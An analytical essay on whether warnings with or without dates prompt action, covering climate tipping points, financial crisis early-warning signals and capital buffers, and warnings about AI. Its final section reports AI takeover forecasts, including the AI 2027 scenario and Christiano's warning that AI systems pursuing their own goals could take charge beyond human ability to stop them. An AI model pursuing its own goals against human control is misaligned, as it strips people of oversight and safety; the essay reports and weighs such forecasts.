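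Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) argue in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* that warnings about climate tipping points attract attention but achieve little else. Climate scientists adopted the phrase in the mid-2000s to convey urgency. James Hansen, one of the first to use it, told a state regulator that the emissions of a single Iowa coal plant might be enough to push ice sheets past a tipping point. More than 2,200 scientific papers now use the term.

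The argument starts from research that found people are more likely to act in advance when a threat seems fairly certain and close in place and time. Climate tipping points are global and abstract, and they involve deep uncertainty, which means that experts cannot agree on the probabilities, including those for timing. Fear of tipping points may get people to click on an article without giving them anything to do.

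Kopp and colleagues argue that democracies often change policy after a crisis that everybody recognises, as New York did when it spent heavily on adapting to climate change after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. A tipping point is unlikely to provide such a moment. Kopp told Grist that nobody will ever stand up and announce, "Today is the day the West Antarctic ice sheet is collapsing."

The missing date is only part of this argument. An ice sheet that takes centuries to melt would create little sense of crisis even if scientists knew the exact year in which the loss became unstoppable. A tipping point without a known date is usually also slow and abstract, and Kopp and colleagues do not try to separate these factors.

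There is little direct evidence on how people respond to warnings about tipping points. Kopp and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which Formanski and colleagues randomly assigned members of the public to read about steady climate change, tipping points or neither. The first two groups did not differ significantly in whether they thought action would work or whether people could control climate change and its catastrophic effects. This is evidence against both the fear that tipping points make people give up and the hope that they inspire people. Because the experiment compared sudden change with gradual change, it cannot show what adding a date would do.

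The other study they cite is Bellamy's 2023 survey of the British public. People knew less about tipping points than about climate change in general, and were more doubtful that society could respond to them effectively. But people who have barely heard of a problem may doubt the solutions for that reason alone.

Tim Lenton, who co-wrote a much-cited 2008 paper on tipping points, told Grist that Kopp and colleagues had misrepresented efforts to clarify the term. He said that tipping points are real and well established, and that readers might conclude they do not exist. In his experience, the idea helps people understand the risks. He has continued to defend it, and led the University of Exeter's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*.

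Lenton is right that the danger exists whatever scientists call it, but that does not answer the claim that the label fails to prompt action. His evidence on that question is personal experience. Kopp and colleagues do not have much stronger evidence, since they describe their claims about fear and policy as hypotheses that others should test. Both sides need evidence on whether governments that heard about tipping points did more than governments that heard only about rising damage, and neither has provided it.

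The most useful part of the critique is a test for anyone who wants governments to plan around tipping points. Officials should be able to name something they would do only if they knew that one was about to be crossed. The electricity company near Parkfield had no such measure, and governments mostly have none for the AMOC. Cutting emissions faster makes sense whether the AMOC would collapse in 2060 or 2160, and the main proposals beyond that are emergency schemes such as reflecting sunlight back into space. A date would help with some decisions, such as when northern European farmers should switch crops, but few governments seem to have planned that far.

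Kopp and colleagues would prefer scientists to talk about "potential surprises" and tell people that every fraction of a degree matters. They don't mention that this message also avoids the problem of an unknown target, which groups in the laboratory games coped with badly. A threshold somewhere between 1.4°C and 8°C is one of the worst targets of this kind. If the damage grows with each fraction of a degree, people can see that every contribution helps.

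### Deadlines that people mistake for cliffs

Governments can set a date or a limit even where no natural one exists. The Paris Agreement aims to keep warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C. Governments negotiated these limits, and scientists have not identified any sudden change at exactly 1.5°C. Yet interviews and survey data from 2017 suggest that many participants in the international climate talks confused the limits with tipping points, and Kopp and colleagues found numerous references to "the 1.5°C tipping point" in the news and in scientific papers.

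A 2018 climate report gave rise to the slogan that the world had "12 years" to act, which made 2030 sound like the year it would be too late. A deadline for action gives no period in which to expect a disaster, so it isn't strictly a dated warning, but someone who hears that there are 12 years left could easily take it as one.

This creates a risk that people will blame scientists for a false alarm they never raised. Warming will probably pass 1.5°C in the late 2020s or the 2030s, which may be about when the slogan's deadline expires. Neither event is likely to bring an immediate, visible catastrophe. Kopp told Grist that if people believe scientists called 1.5°C a tipping point and then nothing happens, scientists could lose credibility just when they need it.

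This is plausible, but the false-alarm research that Kopp and colleagues cite covers weather warnings, which are far more frequent than climate deadlines. The New Madrid surveys may be a better guide. In those surveys, most residents did not decide that the region was safe after Browning's date passed.

A deadline can also be useful even if nothing abrupt happens when it passes. Kopp and colleagues accept that precise targets are valuable milestones, because anyone can check whether a government has met them. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's deadline for pandemic preparations was of this kind. People who repeat such a deadline should explain what it measures and what governments ought to do if they miss it, because a government that expects the world to end in 2030 has no reason to plan for later years.

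### Iceland's decision and the Thames plan

In November 2025 Iceland made a possible collapse of the AMOC a matter of national security without having a date for it. Three months earlier, the journal that published the best-known estimate of the collapse date had moved both ends of the range by more than a decade, and other scientists thought even the corrected range was far too narrow.

Iceland lies in the part of the Atlantic that the current warms, so its ministers could picture the harm to their own country without knowing when it would come. This may have made the warning more persuasive to them than it would be to a government further south. Declaring something a security matter is also much cheaper than protecting a country's food and energy supplies. Iceland's decision is therefore evidence that officials don't always ignore undated warnings, but only weak evidence that they will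 pay for expensive protection without a date. American spending on avian influenza in 2005 is still the stronger counterexample.

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan ties decisions about London's flood defences to the observed sea level and the time each project takes, so planners do not need a fixed date. They call this approach adaptive pathways. They prepare a sequence of options and agree in advance which measurements will trigger a move from one to the next.

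In a hypothetical example not based on the Thames, a barrier protects a city until the sea has risen by 100 centimetres, and a replacement takes 30 years to plan and build. If the sea is rising by one centimetre a year, it will rise another 30 centimetres during the work, so the city must start when the rise reaches 70 centimetres. This trigger is the old barrier's limit minus the rate of rise multiplied by the lead time, and the city can calculate it without predicting the year in which the sea will reach that level.

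The rate of rise still matters. If it doubles to two centimetres a year, the trigger drops to 40 centimetres. A city that discovers the change when the sea has risen by 50 centimetres has 25 years left for a project that takes 30. Planners can guard against this by starting early or by shortening the lead time, for example by reserving land and preparing designs in advance. Some coastal planners already allow for the very fast rise that would follow the collapse of an ice sheet. Kopp and colleagues give this as an example of a risk that needs no special policy for tipping points.

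Sea level suits this method because gauges can measure it directly and it usually changes slowly compared with the time needed to build. The method is harder to apply to the AMOC, but *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026) describes a possible trigger. In its detailed ocean simulation, the Gulf Stream off the American coast jumped 219 kilometres north within two years, and the AMOC collapsed a few decades later. Satellites could detect such a jump, and they already show a slower northward drift.

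A few decades would be enough to build a good deal of protection. But this is a single simulation, in which fresh water entered the ocean slowly, and the real interval could be shorter. The jump might also come too late for emissions cuts to prevent the collapse. A government could reasonably treat the jump as a signal to start adapting, but waiting for it before cutting emissions would be reckless.

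## Warnings of financial crises

Economists had warned of a financial crisis for years before it happened, mostly without giving a date. In 2010, after the crisis, bank regulators agreed on a tool much like the Thames planners' sea-level trigger, except that it responds to borrowing. Finance is a good field for testing whether the warnings failed because they lacked a date. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, publishes transcripts of its policy meetings after five years, so researchers can read what officials told each other before anyone knew the outcome. The evidence here concerns officials and professional investors.

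### What the warnings claimed about timing

Some of the earliest warnings came from economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. In *Asset prices, financial and monetary stability*, Borio and Lowe (2002) told a conference of central bankers and bank supervisors that trouble tends to follow when credit and asset prices both grow very fast, even if inflation is low. They admitted that predicting when a crisis will come is extremely hard, even for someone almost certain that it will, so they looked for signals of a crisis within one, two or three years.

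In data covering 34 countries and 38 crises between 1970 and 1999, the best single signal of a crisis was a ratio of credit to GDP at least four percentage points above its trend. Using a one-year window, this signal appeared before 79% of the crises, but also in about 18% of the quiet periods. Quiet years greatly outnumber crises, so a regulator who relied on it would have had several false signals for each correct one. Also requiring share prices to be 40% above trend cut false signals to under 5% of quiet periods, but missed more crises.

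In August 2003 Borio and his colleague William White presented the argument to the world's leading central bankers at their annual meeting in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. Borio and White (2004), in *Whither monetary and financial stability*, wrote that financial crises build up slowly and that their timing is "rather unpredictable". They suggested that central banks look further ahead than the usual two years and sometimes raise interest rates as insurance, even when inflation was low. They acknowledged that officials might not recognise a dangerous boom until too late, and that higher rates might cause the recession they were meant to prevent. They added that a central bank could not prove afterwards that it had been right, because people would see the wealth it had destroyed but not the larger loss it had avoided.

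Two years later, Raghuram Rajan, the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), spoke at a Jackson Hole conference on the legacy of Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's chairman. He warned that fund managers' pay encouraged them to take hidden risks, and that banks might one day stop lending to each other. He gave no date, and thought the chance of a catastrophe had grown but was still small. Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary, replied that the premise was largely misguided.

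The economist Nouriel Roubini came closest to giving a date. In the summer of 2006 he put the chance of an American recession in 2007 at 70%, and in September he told an audience at the IMF to expect a housing bust and a deep recession. The economist who responded to the talk pointed out that Roubini had not used a mathematical model. The recession began in December 2007.

Roubini's forecast had a probability and a time window, but it moved decision makers no more than the other warnings did. This counts only slightly against the thesis. He had been predicting trouble for the American economy for some years, so his listeners had some reason to discount him. By September 2006, banks had also already made most of the bad loans, so it was too late to prevent the boom, though a date could still have helped banks raise capital before the losses came.

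### The British Academy's letter to the Queen

When Queen Elizabeth visited the London School of Economics in November 2008, she asked why nobody had noticed the crisis coming. The British Academy held a forum on her question the following June, and two of its fellows summarised the answer in a letter.

In *The Global Financial Crisis*, Besley and Hennessy (2009) told Queen Elizabeth II that many people had foreseen the crisis, but nobody had foreseen its exact form, timing or ferocity. They wrote that what matters is "not just to predict the nature of the problem but also its timing".

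This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the participants included senior people from the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority, which had supervised the banks that failed. They were in the same position as the American policy officials who complained after the invasion of Czechoslovakia that nobody had warned them specifically enough.

Timing is also a fairly small part of the letter's explanation. It was not clear that the authorities had either the will or the legal powers to act. Households had cheap credit, bankers had large bonuses, and the government had tax revenue to spend on schools and hospitals, so hardly anyone wanted the boom to end. One major bank reputedly employed 4,000 risk managers, but risk managers mostly studied particular loans and products, and no single authority was responsible for the whole system. Besley and Hennessy concluded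 that the main failure was one of "collective imagination".

### What officials said before the crisis

Stephen Golub, Ayse Kaya and Michael Reay read the Federal Reserve's transcripts to find out why it had not acted, and summarised their findings on VoxEU. The committee that sets interest rates did discuss the danger. At a long session on housing in June 2005, some staff members said American homes might be overvalued by as much as 20%. Governor Susan Bies worried that lenders were repeating risky practices from the past. But by the end of the second day she was "not overly concerned", because banks had record profits and plenty of capital.

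Golub and colleagues attribute this calm partly to the belief, shared by Greenspan and his successor, Ben Bernanke, that bubbles were very hard to identify and that bursting one early could do harm. Both men preferred to limit the damage after a crash, which did not require knowing its date in advance. The Federal Reserve had done this fairly successfully when technology shares collapsed in 2000 and 2001.

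The committee's habits also made serious debate unlikely. Members gave prepared statements of about five minutes each. The staff's main economic model included only a limited financial sector, and the people who supervised banks rarely attended. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose near collapse in 1998 had involved similar risks, came up only twice between 1999 and 2006, both times in passing.

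The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office reached a similar verdict on its own institution in 2011. It blamed groupthink, a conviction that large rich economies were unlikely to suffer a crisis, and a culture that discouraged staff from challenging the prevailing view. *Early Analysis and Diagnosis of Factors Leading to the Crisis*, an annex to the office's report, lists warnings from inside and outside the IMF. In 2004, for example, the IMF was "particularly concerned" about house prices in Britain, Ireland and Spain, and somewhat less concerned about those in the United States.

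The list makes the warnings look more reliable than they did at the time, because the evaluators chose them after the crisis and had no reason to include warnings of crises that never happened. The political scientists Andrew Hindmoor and Allan McConnell similarly argue that in Britain, warnings that seem obvious in hindsight reached officials mixed with reassuring news, and that officials judged the risks acceptable.

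The best evidence for the thesis comes from White (2010), one of the people who gave the warnings. He recalled that the BIS had warned since the Asian crisis of 1997 that excessive credit would eventually cause a collapse in the main financial centres. When nothing happened for over a decade, "People just stopped listening". At least two members of the Federal Reserve's committee were always at the bimonthly BIS meetings, but White had read that the committee never discussed the subject before the crisis, which the transcript of June 2005 shows was an exaggeration.

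Yet White gave less weight to being early than to the profits that banks were making, and perhaps the most weight to economic models in which such a crisis could not happen.

Most officials believed that banks were safe, so they had no reason to ask when banks would fail. The transcripts do not show officials who accepted the danger and were only waiting for a date. The missing date may still have contributed to the belief that banks were safe, as White's account suggests, because each year without a crisis made the warnings less credible.

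### Why being early is expensive

An investor who foresees a crash can lose a lot of money before it comes. Michael Burry, a Californian fund manager, began in 2005 to buy contracts that would pay out if American mortgage bonds failed. He had to keep paying premiums while the boom lasted. His fund lost about 18% in 2006, and many of his clients demanded their money back. He refused to release much of it, and the contracts made a very large profit over the next two years. Returning the money would have forced him to sell the contracts too soon.

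Suppose that such protection costs $2 million a year and pays $50 million in a crash, and that the chance of a crash is 10% a year. The protection is worth $5 million a year on average, more than twice its cost. But if clients leave after three years of losses, a manager who has judged the odds perfectly still has a 73% chance of losing the business, because that is the chance of three years without a crash.

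Refusing to join a boom can be nearly as costly as betting against it. Julian Robertson would not buy internet shares in the late 1990s, and investors withdrew billions from his firm, Tiger Management. He announced the firm's closure in March 2000, the month technology shares peaked.

Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier explained in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003) why professional traders may knowingly keep a bubble going. In their model, the price of a share grows faster than the interest rate and, at some unknown moment, rises above what the share is worth. Traders discover this one after another, and none of them knows how many others found out earlier. No trader can burst the bubble alone. It bursts when enough traders have sold, or eventually by itself.

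Each trader wants to sell just before that happens. It pays to stay in the market as long as

h < (g − r) / β

where h is the hazard rate of a crash, g is the growth rate of the price, r is the interest rate, and β is the share of the price that would disappear in a crash. If the price is growing 10 percentage points faster than the interest rate and a crash would wipe out 40% of it, a trader should stay until the hazard rate reaches 25% a year.

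In the model, traders sell when they think others are about to, so news that everyone receives at once can set off a crash even if it has no bearing on what the shares are worth. If a trusted central bank announced that share prices would collapse in June, people would sell in May, or immediately. An official who knew the date of a market crash would therefore make it wrong by announcing it.

Regulators can lose support by acting early. If they restrain banks in a boom, borrowers and builders complain at once. Borio and White also warned that lending would move from the banks to markets that the rules did not cover, so the regulators might achieve little.

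### A 40% chance within three years

A regulator who can't know when a financial crisis will start may still have a good estimate of how likely one is. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) estimates this probability from data on 42 countries between 1950 and 2016. A country enters the paper's "red zone" when, over the previous three years, growth in debt relative to GDP has been in the top fifth of all the years in the data and growth in asset prices has been in the top third. The paper defines one zone for businesses, using share prices, and another for households, using house prices. For a country to enter the business zone, its business debt must rise by about nine percentage points of GDP in three years.

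In either zone, the chance that a financial crisis would begin within three years was roughly 40%. When neither debt nor asset prices were growing unusually fast, it was about 7%. The odds for different periods were as follows:

| Situation | Within one year | Two years | Three years | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business red zone | 13% | 27% | 45% | 48% |
| Household red zone | 14% | 26% | 37% | 41% |
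| Middling growth in business debt and share prices | 5% | 7% | 8% | 10% |
| Middling growth in household debt and house prices | 3% | 3% | 3% | 7% |

These figures imply a rough time window. For a country in the business zone that has avoided a crisis so far, the chance of one is about 13% in the first year, 16% in the second, 25% in the third and 5% in the fourth, which is close to normal. Each year's estimate rests on few cases, so the exact pattern may be partly due to chance. A country whose boom continues enters the zone again.

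A 40% chance over three years is about 16% a year. At that rate, traders in the numerical example above would stay in the market, although a 40% chance of a banking crisis ought to alarm a government. The comparison is loose, since a banking crisis isn't the same as a fall in share prices, but it shows why officials should not be reassured when experienced investors are still buying.

Several officials who managed the 2008 crisis have called financial crises unpredictable. Henry Paulson, the treasury secretary at the time, said this of their cause, timing and severity. Greenwood and colleagues tested whether their pattern depended on hindsight by defining fast growth in each year using only the data available by then. Under this definition, being in the business zone raised the chance of a crisis within three years by 34 percentage points instead of 38, and being in the household zone raised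 it by 24 instead of 30. The business result was almost the same when they left out data from after 2000, so officials could have known much of this before the American housing boom.

### How often the regulator would seem wrong

Suppose a regulator tightens the rules whenever a country is in the business red zone, and this makes crises milder without preventing any. After a signal, there would be no crisis within one year in 87% of cases, within two years in 73%, and within three years in 55%. The last figure represents 41 of the 75 signals in the data, each of which covers one country in one year.

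The regulator would look even worse if the policy worked, because warnings of prevented crises would look like false alarms. If it prevented 11 of the crises that followed the other 34 signals, for instance, apparent false alarms would rise from 41 to 52, or 69% of the 75 signals.

Changing the definition of the signal only exchanges one kind of error for the other:

| Signal | Signals with no crisis within three years | Crises that came without a signal |
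|---|---|---|
| Both red zones at once | 4 of 19 (21%) | 37 of 44 (84%) |
| Business red zone | 41 of 75 (55%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Either red zone | 109 of 170 (64%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Either zone, with lower thresholds | 412 of 515 (80%) | 9 of 50 (18%) |

Some of these false alarms were early warnings of a real crisis. The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006, and its crisis began in 2007. The signals of 2002 and 2003 count as false alarms because no crisis followed within three years. A regulator who acted on the first signal would have seemed wrong for five years, longer than a presidential term, while house prices kept rising and other countries' banks kept making money.

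Whether a warning is worth acting on depends on the costs of a missed crisis and a false alarm. Greenwood and colleagues put the cost of a crisis at 150% of a year's GDP, because output usually doesn't return to its old path. They consider a measure that makes a crisis 30% less severe but lowers GDP by 1% for two years if no crisis comes. It would therefore save 45% of a year's GDP in a crisis, at the risk of losing 2% on a false alarm. At a 40% chance of a crisis, the expected saving is 18% of a year's GDP and the expected loss is 1.2%. Doing nothing would make sense only if the measure reduced the severity of a crisis by about 2% or less.

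The 30% is an assumption, and Greenwood and colleagues say they lack rigorous estimates of it. They also suggest that false alarms may do little harm, since economies grew at a normal rate after red-zone signals that no crisis followed. This shows that many booms end harmlessly when governments mostly leave them alone, but not how much harm an unnecessary intervention would have done. Even so, the gap between 18% and 1.2% is wide enough that it would remain after a large error in either figure.

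The public gains on average from a policy that seems mistaken most of the time, but the regulator has to answer for each apparent mistake.

### A capital buffer that needs no date

The countercyclical capital buffer is meant to make early action routine. Bank regulators from the main economies agreed on it in 2010 as part of the Basel III rules. A bank's capital is the money its owners stand to lose before its depositors and other creditors do. When credit is growing too fast, the national regulator can require banks to hold more capital. In a crisis, the regulator cancels this extra requirement so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending.

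The standard guide for setting the countercyclical capital buffer uses the signal that Borio and Lowe tested in 2002, the gap between the ratio of credit to GDP and its trend. The buffer is zero until the gap reaches two percentage points, then rises linearly to 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets at a gap of ten points. At six points the buffer is 1.25%, so a bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets needs another £1.25 billion of capital.

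Banks normally have 12 months to comply with an increase. That is short enough to be useful because, in Greenwood and colleagues' data, when a crisis followed a business red-zone signal, the first signal came an average of 2.9 years before the crisis.

The guide is only advice, however, and regulators differ in how willing they are to use it. In March 2019 the Federal Reserve's board voted four to one to leave the American buffer at zero, with Lael Brainard dissenting. The Bank of England raised the British buffer to 1% in 2018, although the credit gap was negative and it could have done nothing under the guide. When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, the Bank cut the buffer to zero and estimated that this would support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses. That figure is for what lenders could lend, and nobody can observe how much they would have lent without the cut.

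British officials had prepared without a date or even a signal, and the money was useful in a crisis that had nothing to do with credit. The Bank of England has since treated 2% as the normal level for the buffer, and several other countries have also decided to keep some buffer permanently. A standing precaution of this kind avoids most of the problem of timing, because nobody has to announce that a boom has become dangerous.

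The best evidence that such cushions work comes from an older Spanish rule. Starting in 2000, the Bank of Spain made banks set aside extra money in good years against losses on loans that still looked healthy. Gabriel Jiménez, Steven Ongena and colleagues (2017) found that when the crisis came, firms could borrow more if their banks had built up larger reserves. One percentage point more in reserves went with about nine percentage points more credit. But the rule was too mild for the size of the boom, and Spain still had a severe banking crisis and needed about €41 billion of European money in 2012 to rescue its banks.

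The Spanish case is evidence against the strong form of the thesis, because officials acted years ahead on a danger that had no date. But they chose a measure mild enough for banks and politicians to tolerate during the boom, so it gave only partial protection.

### Warnings about AI-related share prices in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Bank of England warned that the risk of a sharp fall in share prices had increased, and compared the valuations of technology companies with those at the peak of the internet boom. The IMF issued a similar warning the same week. Neither institution said when to expect a fall, but Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, told the BBC that a serious one might come in the next six months to two years, a period that ends in October 2027.

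The Bank of England repeated its concern in December, in the same report where it cut its benchmark for banks' capital from 14% of risk-weighted assets to 13%. It argued that banks had become safer since it set the old figure, which may be true, and it left the countercyclical buffer at 2%. Still, the officials who wrote the warning clearly did not conclude from it that banks needed more capital.

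A year later the warnings were more detailed but no more precise about timing. On 1 October 2026 the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, said that the AI boom could set off wider market shocks if company earnings or productivity disappointed, according to The News International's *AI boom could trigger severe market shocks, Bank of England warns* (2026). The IMF similarly warned that markets could become unstable if investment, borrowing and expected profits ran ahead of actual productivity gains, according to IANS's *IMF warns AI boom could spark market turmoil* (2026).

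These conditions don't work as triggers, because neither institution gave a figure for how large a disappointment would be too large, or a response that would follow. Regulators can still use them to decide what to watch. The IMF also pointed to how companies were financing the boom. Stan (2026), in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*, describes the fund's concern about "circular" deals, in which suppliers typically invest in their own customers. Colliander (2026), in *IMF*, adds that the fund saw a false sense of security in markets that had held up well since the spring, while the AI sector's debts were growing quickly.

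On 19 November the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, called enthusiasm for AI "way too high". She saw no major correction at that point but expected "perhaps a little bit more", according to EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Sees More AI Market Correction as Debt Risks Rise*. The forecast gave no date or size, so almost any later fall in the market would fit it.

The Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies, was at about 26,500 that day, compared with roughly 25,000 when the first warnings came out in October 2025. An investor who sold then would have missed a gain of about 6%, which is small compared with what acting early cost Burry or Robertson. The warnings do not seem to have slowed the borrowing, since the IMF was more worried about debt in 2026 than a year earlier.

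Greenwood and colleagues' red zone offers a rough check on how dangerous the AI boom is for banks. American GDP is about $30 trillion, so business debt would have to grow by at least $2.7 trillion in three years to enter the red zone for businesses. The $1.4 trillion of circular deals would be about half of that even if all of it were new debt. By this measure, AI borrowing alone may not be enough to signal a banking crisis, though other companies are borrowing too. Shareholders could still lose a great deal, as they did when the internet boom ended in 2000 without a banking crisis in the United States.

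## Warnings about AI from 2023 to 2026 and the responses to them

Some researchers and AI executives warn that people could lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves, and that many or all of us could die as a result. Since 2023 they have issued this warning sometimes without a date, sometimes with a year, and sometimes with a three-year window. The evidence on responses covers officials and the public.

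### Two statements without a date

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave no date, probability or remedy, which probably made it easier to sign for people who disagreed about all three.

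Governments responded in 2023. Britain announced a summit on AI safety in June and held it in November, and 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration there. In October President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. Britain and the United States also set up institutes to test new models. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025. These responses are weak evidence against the thesis, because the measures required little. Millions of people had also been using ChatGPT for months, so ministers would have noticed AI without a warning.

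The second statement, in October 2025, asked for much more. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental work. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely, and strong public support. The statement mentioned that companies hoped to build superintelligence within a decade, but did not say when to expect a disaster. The institute was interested in timing, however. It had just surveyed 2,000 American adults, and *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which presents the results, includes a section on timelines and probabilities.

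No major government adopted the ban. Neither statement had a date, so a missing date can't explain why one was followed by action and the other wasn't. A better explanation is that the ban would have required governments to give up more, although the American government also changed between the two statements.

California allows a closer comparison because the same governor acted on two AI safety bills. In September 2024 Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and exposed them to lawsuits if they did not. A year later, with the date of any catastrophe still unknown, he signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

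### A scenario with a year in its title

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues thought most claims about the future of AI were frustratingly vague. Their scenario, *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described period by period how AI might take over programming and then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. It had two endings, one with a race between developers and one with a slowdown. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked at OpenAI and by then ran a small research group, the AI Futures Project.

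The scenario's website received almost a million visits within a few weeks. In May, Vice President JD Vance told a New York Times columnist that he had read the scenario. Despite this dated warning, the administration's policy for the next year was mainly to speed up AI development.

The date in *AI 2027* was less firm than its title suggested. Its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but a forecaster could say that while giving 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less, which leaves an 80% chance that 2027 is wrong. The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, was later for both Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that a vague forecast is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to examine.

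The two men have since revised their medians several times. The table gives the date by which each thought there was a 50% chance that AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The figures up to January 2026 come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Those for April 2026 apply the shift of about a year and a half that the group announced that month.

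| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, with the scenario | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range for all the authors) | The same |

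Kokotajlo's and Lifland's estimates had moved much further before 2025. Kokotajlo's median went from around 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022, and Lifland's was still 2060 in 2021.

The delays of 2025 had several causes. Lifland moved his date in July partly because the group had corrected its model, and by November Kokotajlo thought events were going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) checked the scenario's numerical predictions and found that progress had run at about 65% of the expected pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this estimate to about 75%.

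The April revision, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the forecast date earlier. It relied mainly on the "time horizon", the testing organisation METR's measure of the longest programming tasks AI can complete, based on how long those tasks take a skilled person. Kokotajlo now thought this horizon doubled every four months instead of every five and a half. He also lowered the horizon AI would need to replace programmers from three years of work to one, because a new model had impressed him. At one doubling every four months, lowering the required horizon alone brings the date forward by about six months.

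### How a small change in the inputs moves the date

The August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), includes a model simple enough to work through by hand. It predicts when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

The model starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. The gain is the speedup minus one, so programmers working twice as fast is a gain of 1. Kokotajlo's central estimates were that programmers were already twice as fast, that the gain doubles every five months, and that the company could do without humans once coding was 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

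Each of these inputs is uncertain. Kokotajlo thought that the present speed-up could hardly be lower than 1.04 times. From that starting point, the gain has to double almost nine times to grow from 0.04 to 19, which moves the date to the spring of 2030. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which gives November 2027 with his original starting point. The same method therefore produces dates two and a half years apart. Estimates of the AMOC's collapse were similarly sensitive to assumptions, but the AI forecasts will be tested much sooner.

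The latest revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI had sped progress up by 1.7 times, which put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. They all now thought a company would probably be able to replace its entire human research staff with AI in 2027. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given this only a 50% chance before 2029.

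They admitted that their model had not predicted the acceleration. Even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, so the August forecast was too confident. The new forecast could also be too confident, because it relied most heavily on METR's report, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. At the low end of that range, the case for 2027 would be much weaker.

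The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, a condition the group stated clearly only in August. Lifland and colleagues want governments and companies to pause or slow development, so their warning, like the one about the AMOC, may look like a false alarm if people act on it.

### Whether the revisions cost credibility

Newspapers treated the delay as a retreat. In January 2026 the Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror published similar stories. The AI Futures Project objected that several articles implied it had been confident about 2027. Some also compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a new median or with results based on Lifland's more cautious assumptions, which makes a delay look longer than it is. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about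 two and a half years. The group accepted some blame because it had not displayed its old medians prominently, and added a note to the scenario explaining what the year meant.

David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had already drawn a stronger conclusion. In August 2025 he wrote on X that the "doomer narratives" were wrong because no rapid take-off had happened, although the year in the scenario's title was still more than a year away. Sacks had been sceptical from the start, so his remark is better evidence that critics can use a date against a warning than that anybody lost trust.

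Other forecasters seem to regard revisions as routine and to value a dated prediction because it can turn out to be wrong. In a comment on the copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) posted to the forum LessWrong, one forecaster said their own view fell between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then rechecked their numbers and withdrew the claim. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 only about a 6% chance of coming true. But it said that the company deserved some credit for making a prediction at all, and that a more precise one would have been better.

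They have a point about the direction of the revisions. Forecasters who learn honestly from new evidence should sometimes move a date earlier and sometimes later. If Kokotajlo had only postponed the date, readers would have good reason to expect another postponement and ignore him. But his forecast of November 2026 is close to his median when the scenario came out, so readers who missed every revision would not be far from his current view.

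The scenario's record also looks better now than it did in January. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that most people had expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. The heads of AI companies expected slightly too much. Todd's comparison included forecasts of his own that had been too slow.

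Nobody seems to have surveyed readers or officials before and after a revision to see whether their trust changed. The claim that changing the date damaged the authors' credibility is therefore based only on a few headlines and one hostile adviser.

### Christiano's three-year window

Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback. In November 2026, soon after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, he opened a series of public lectures in Toronto with the point he considered most important, that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that people could no more stop them than one person could stop the American military.

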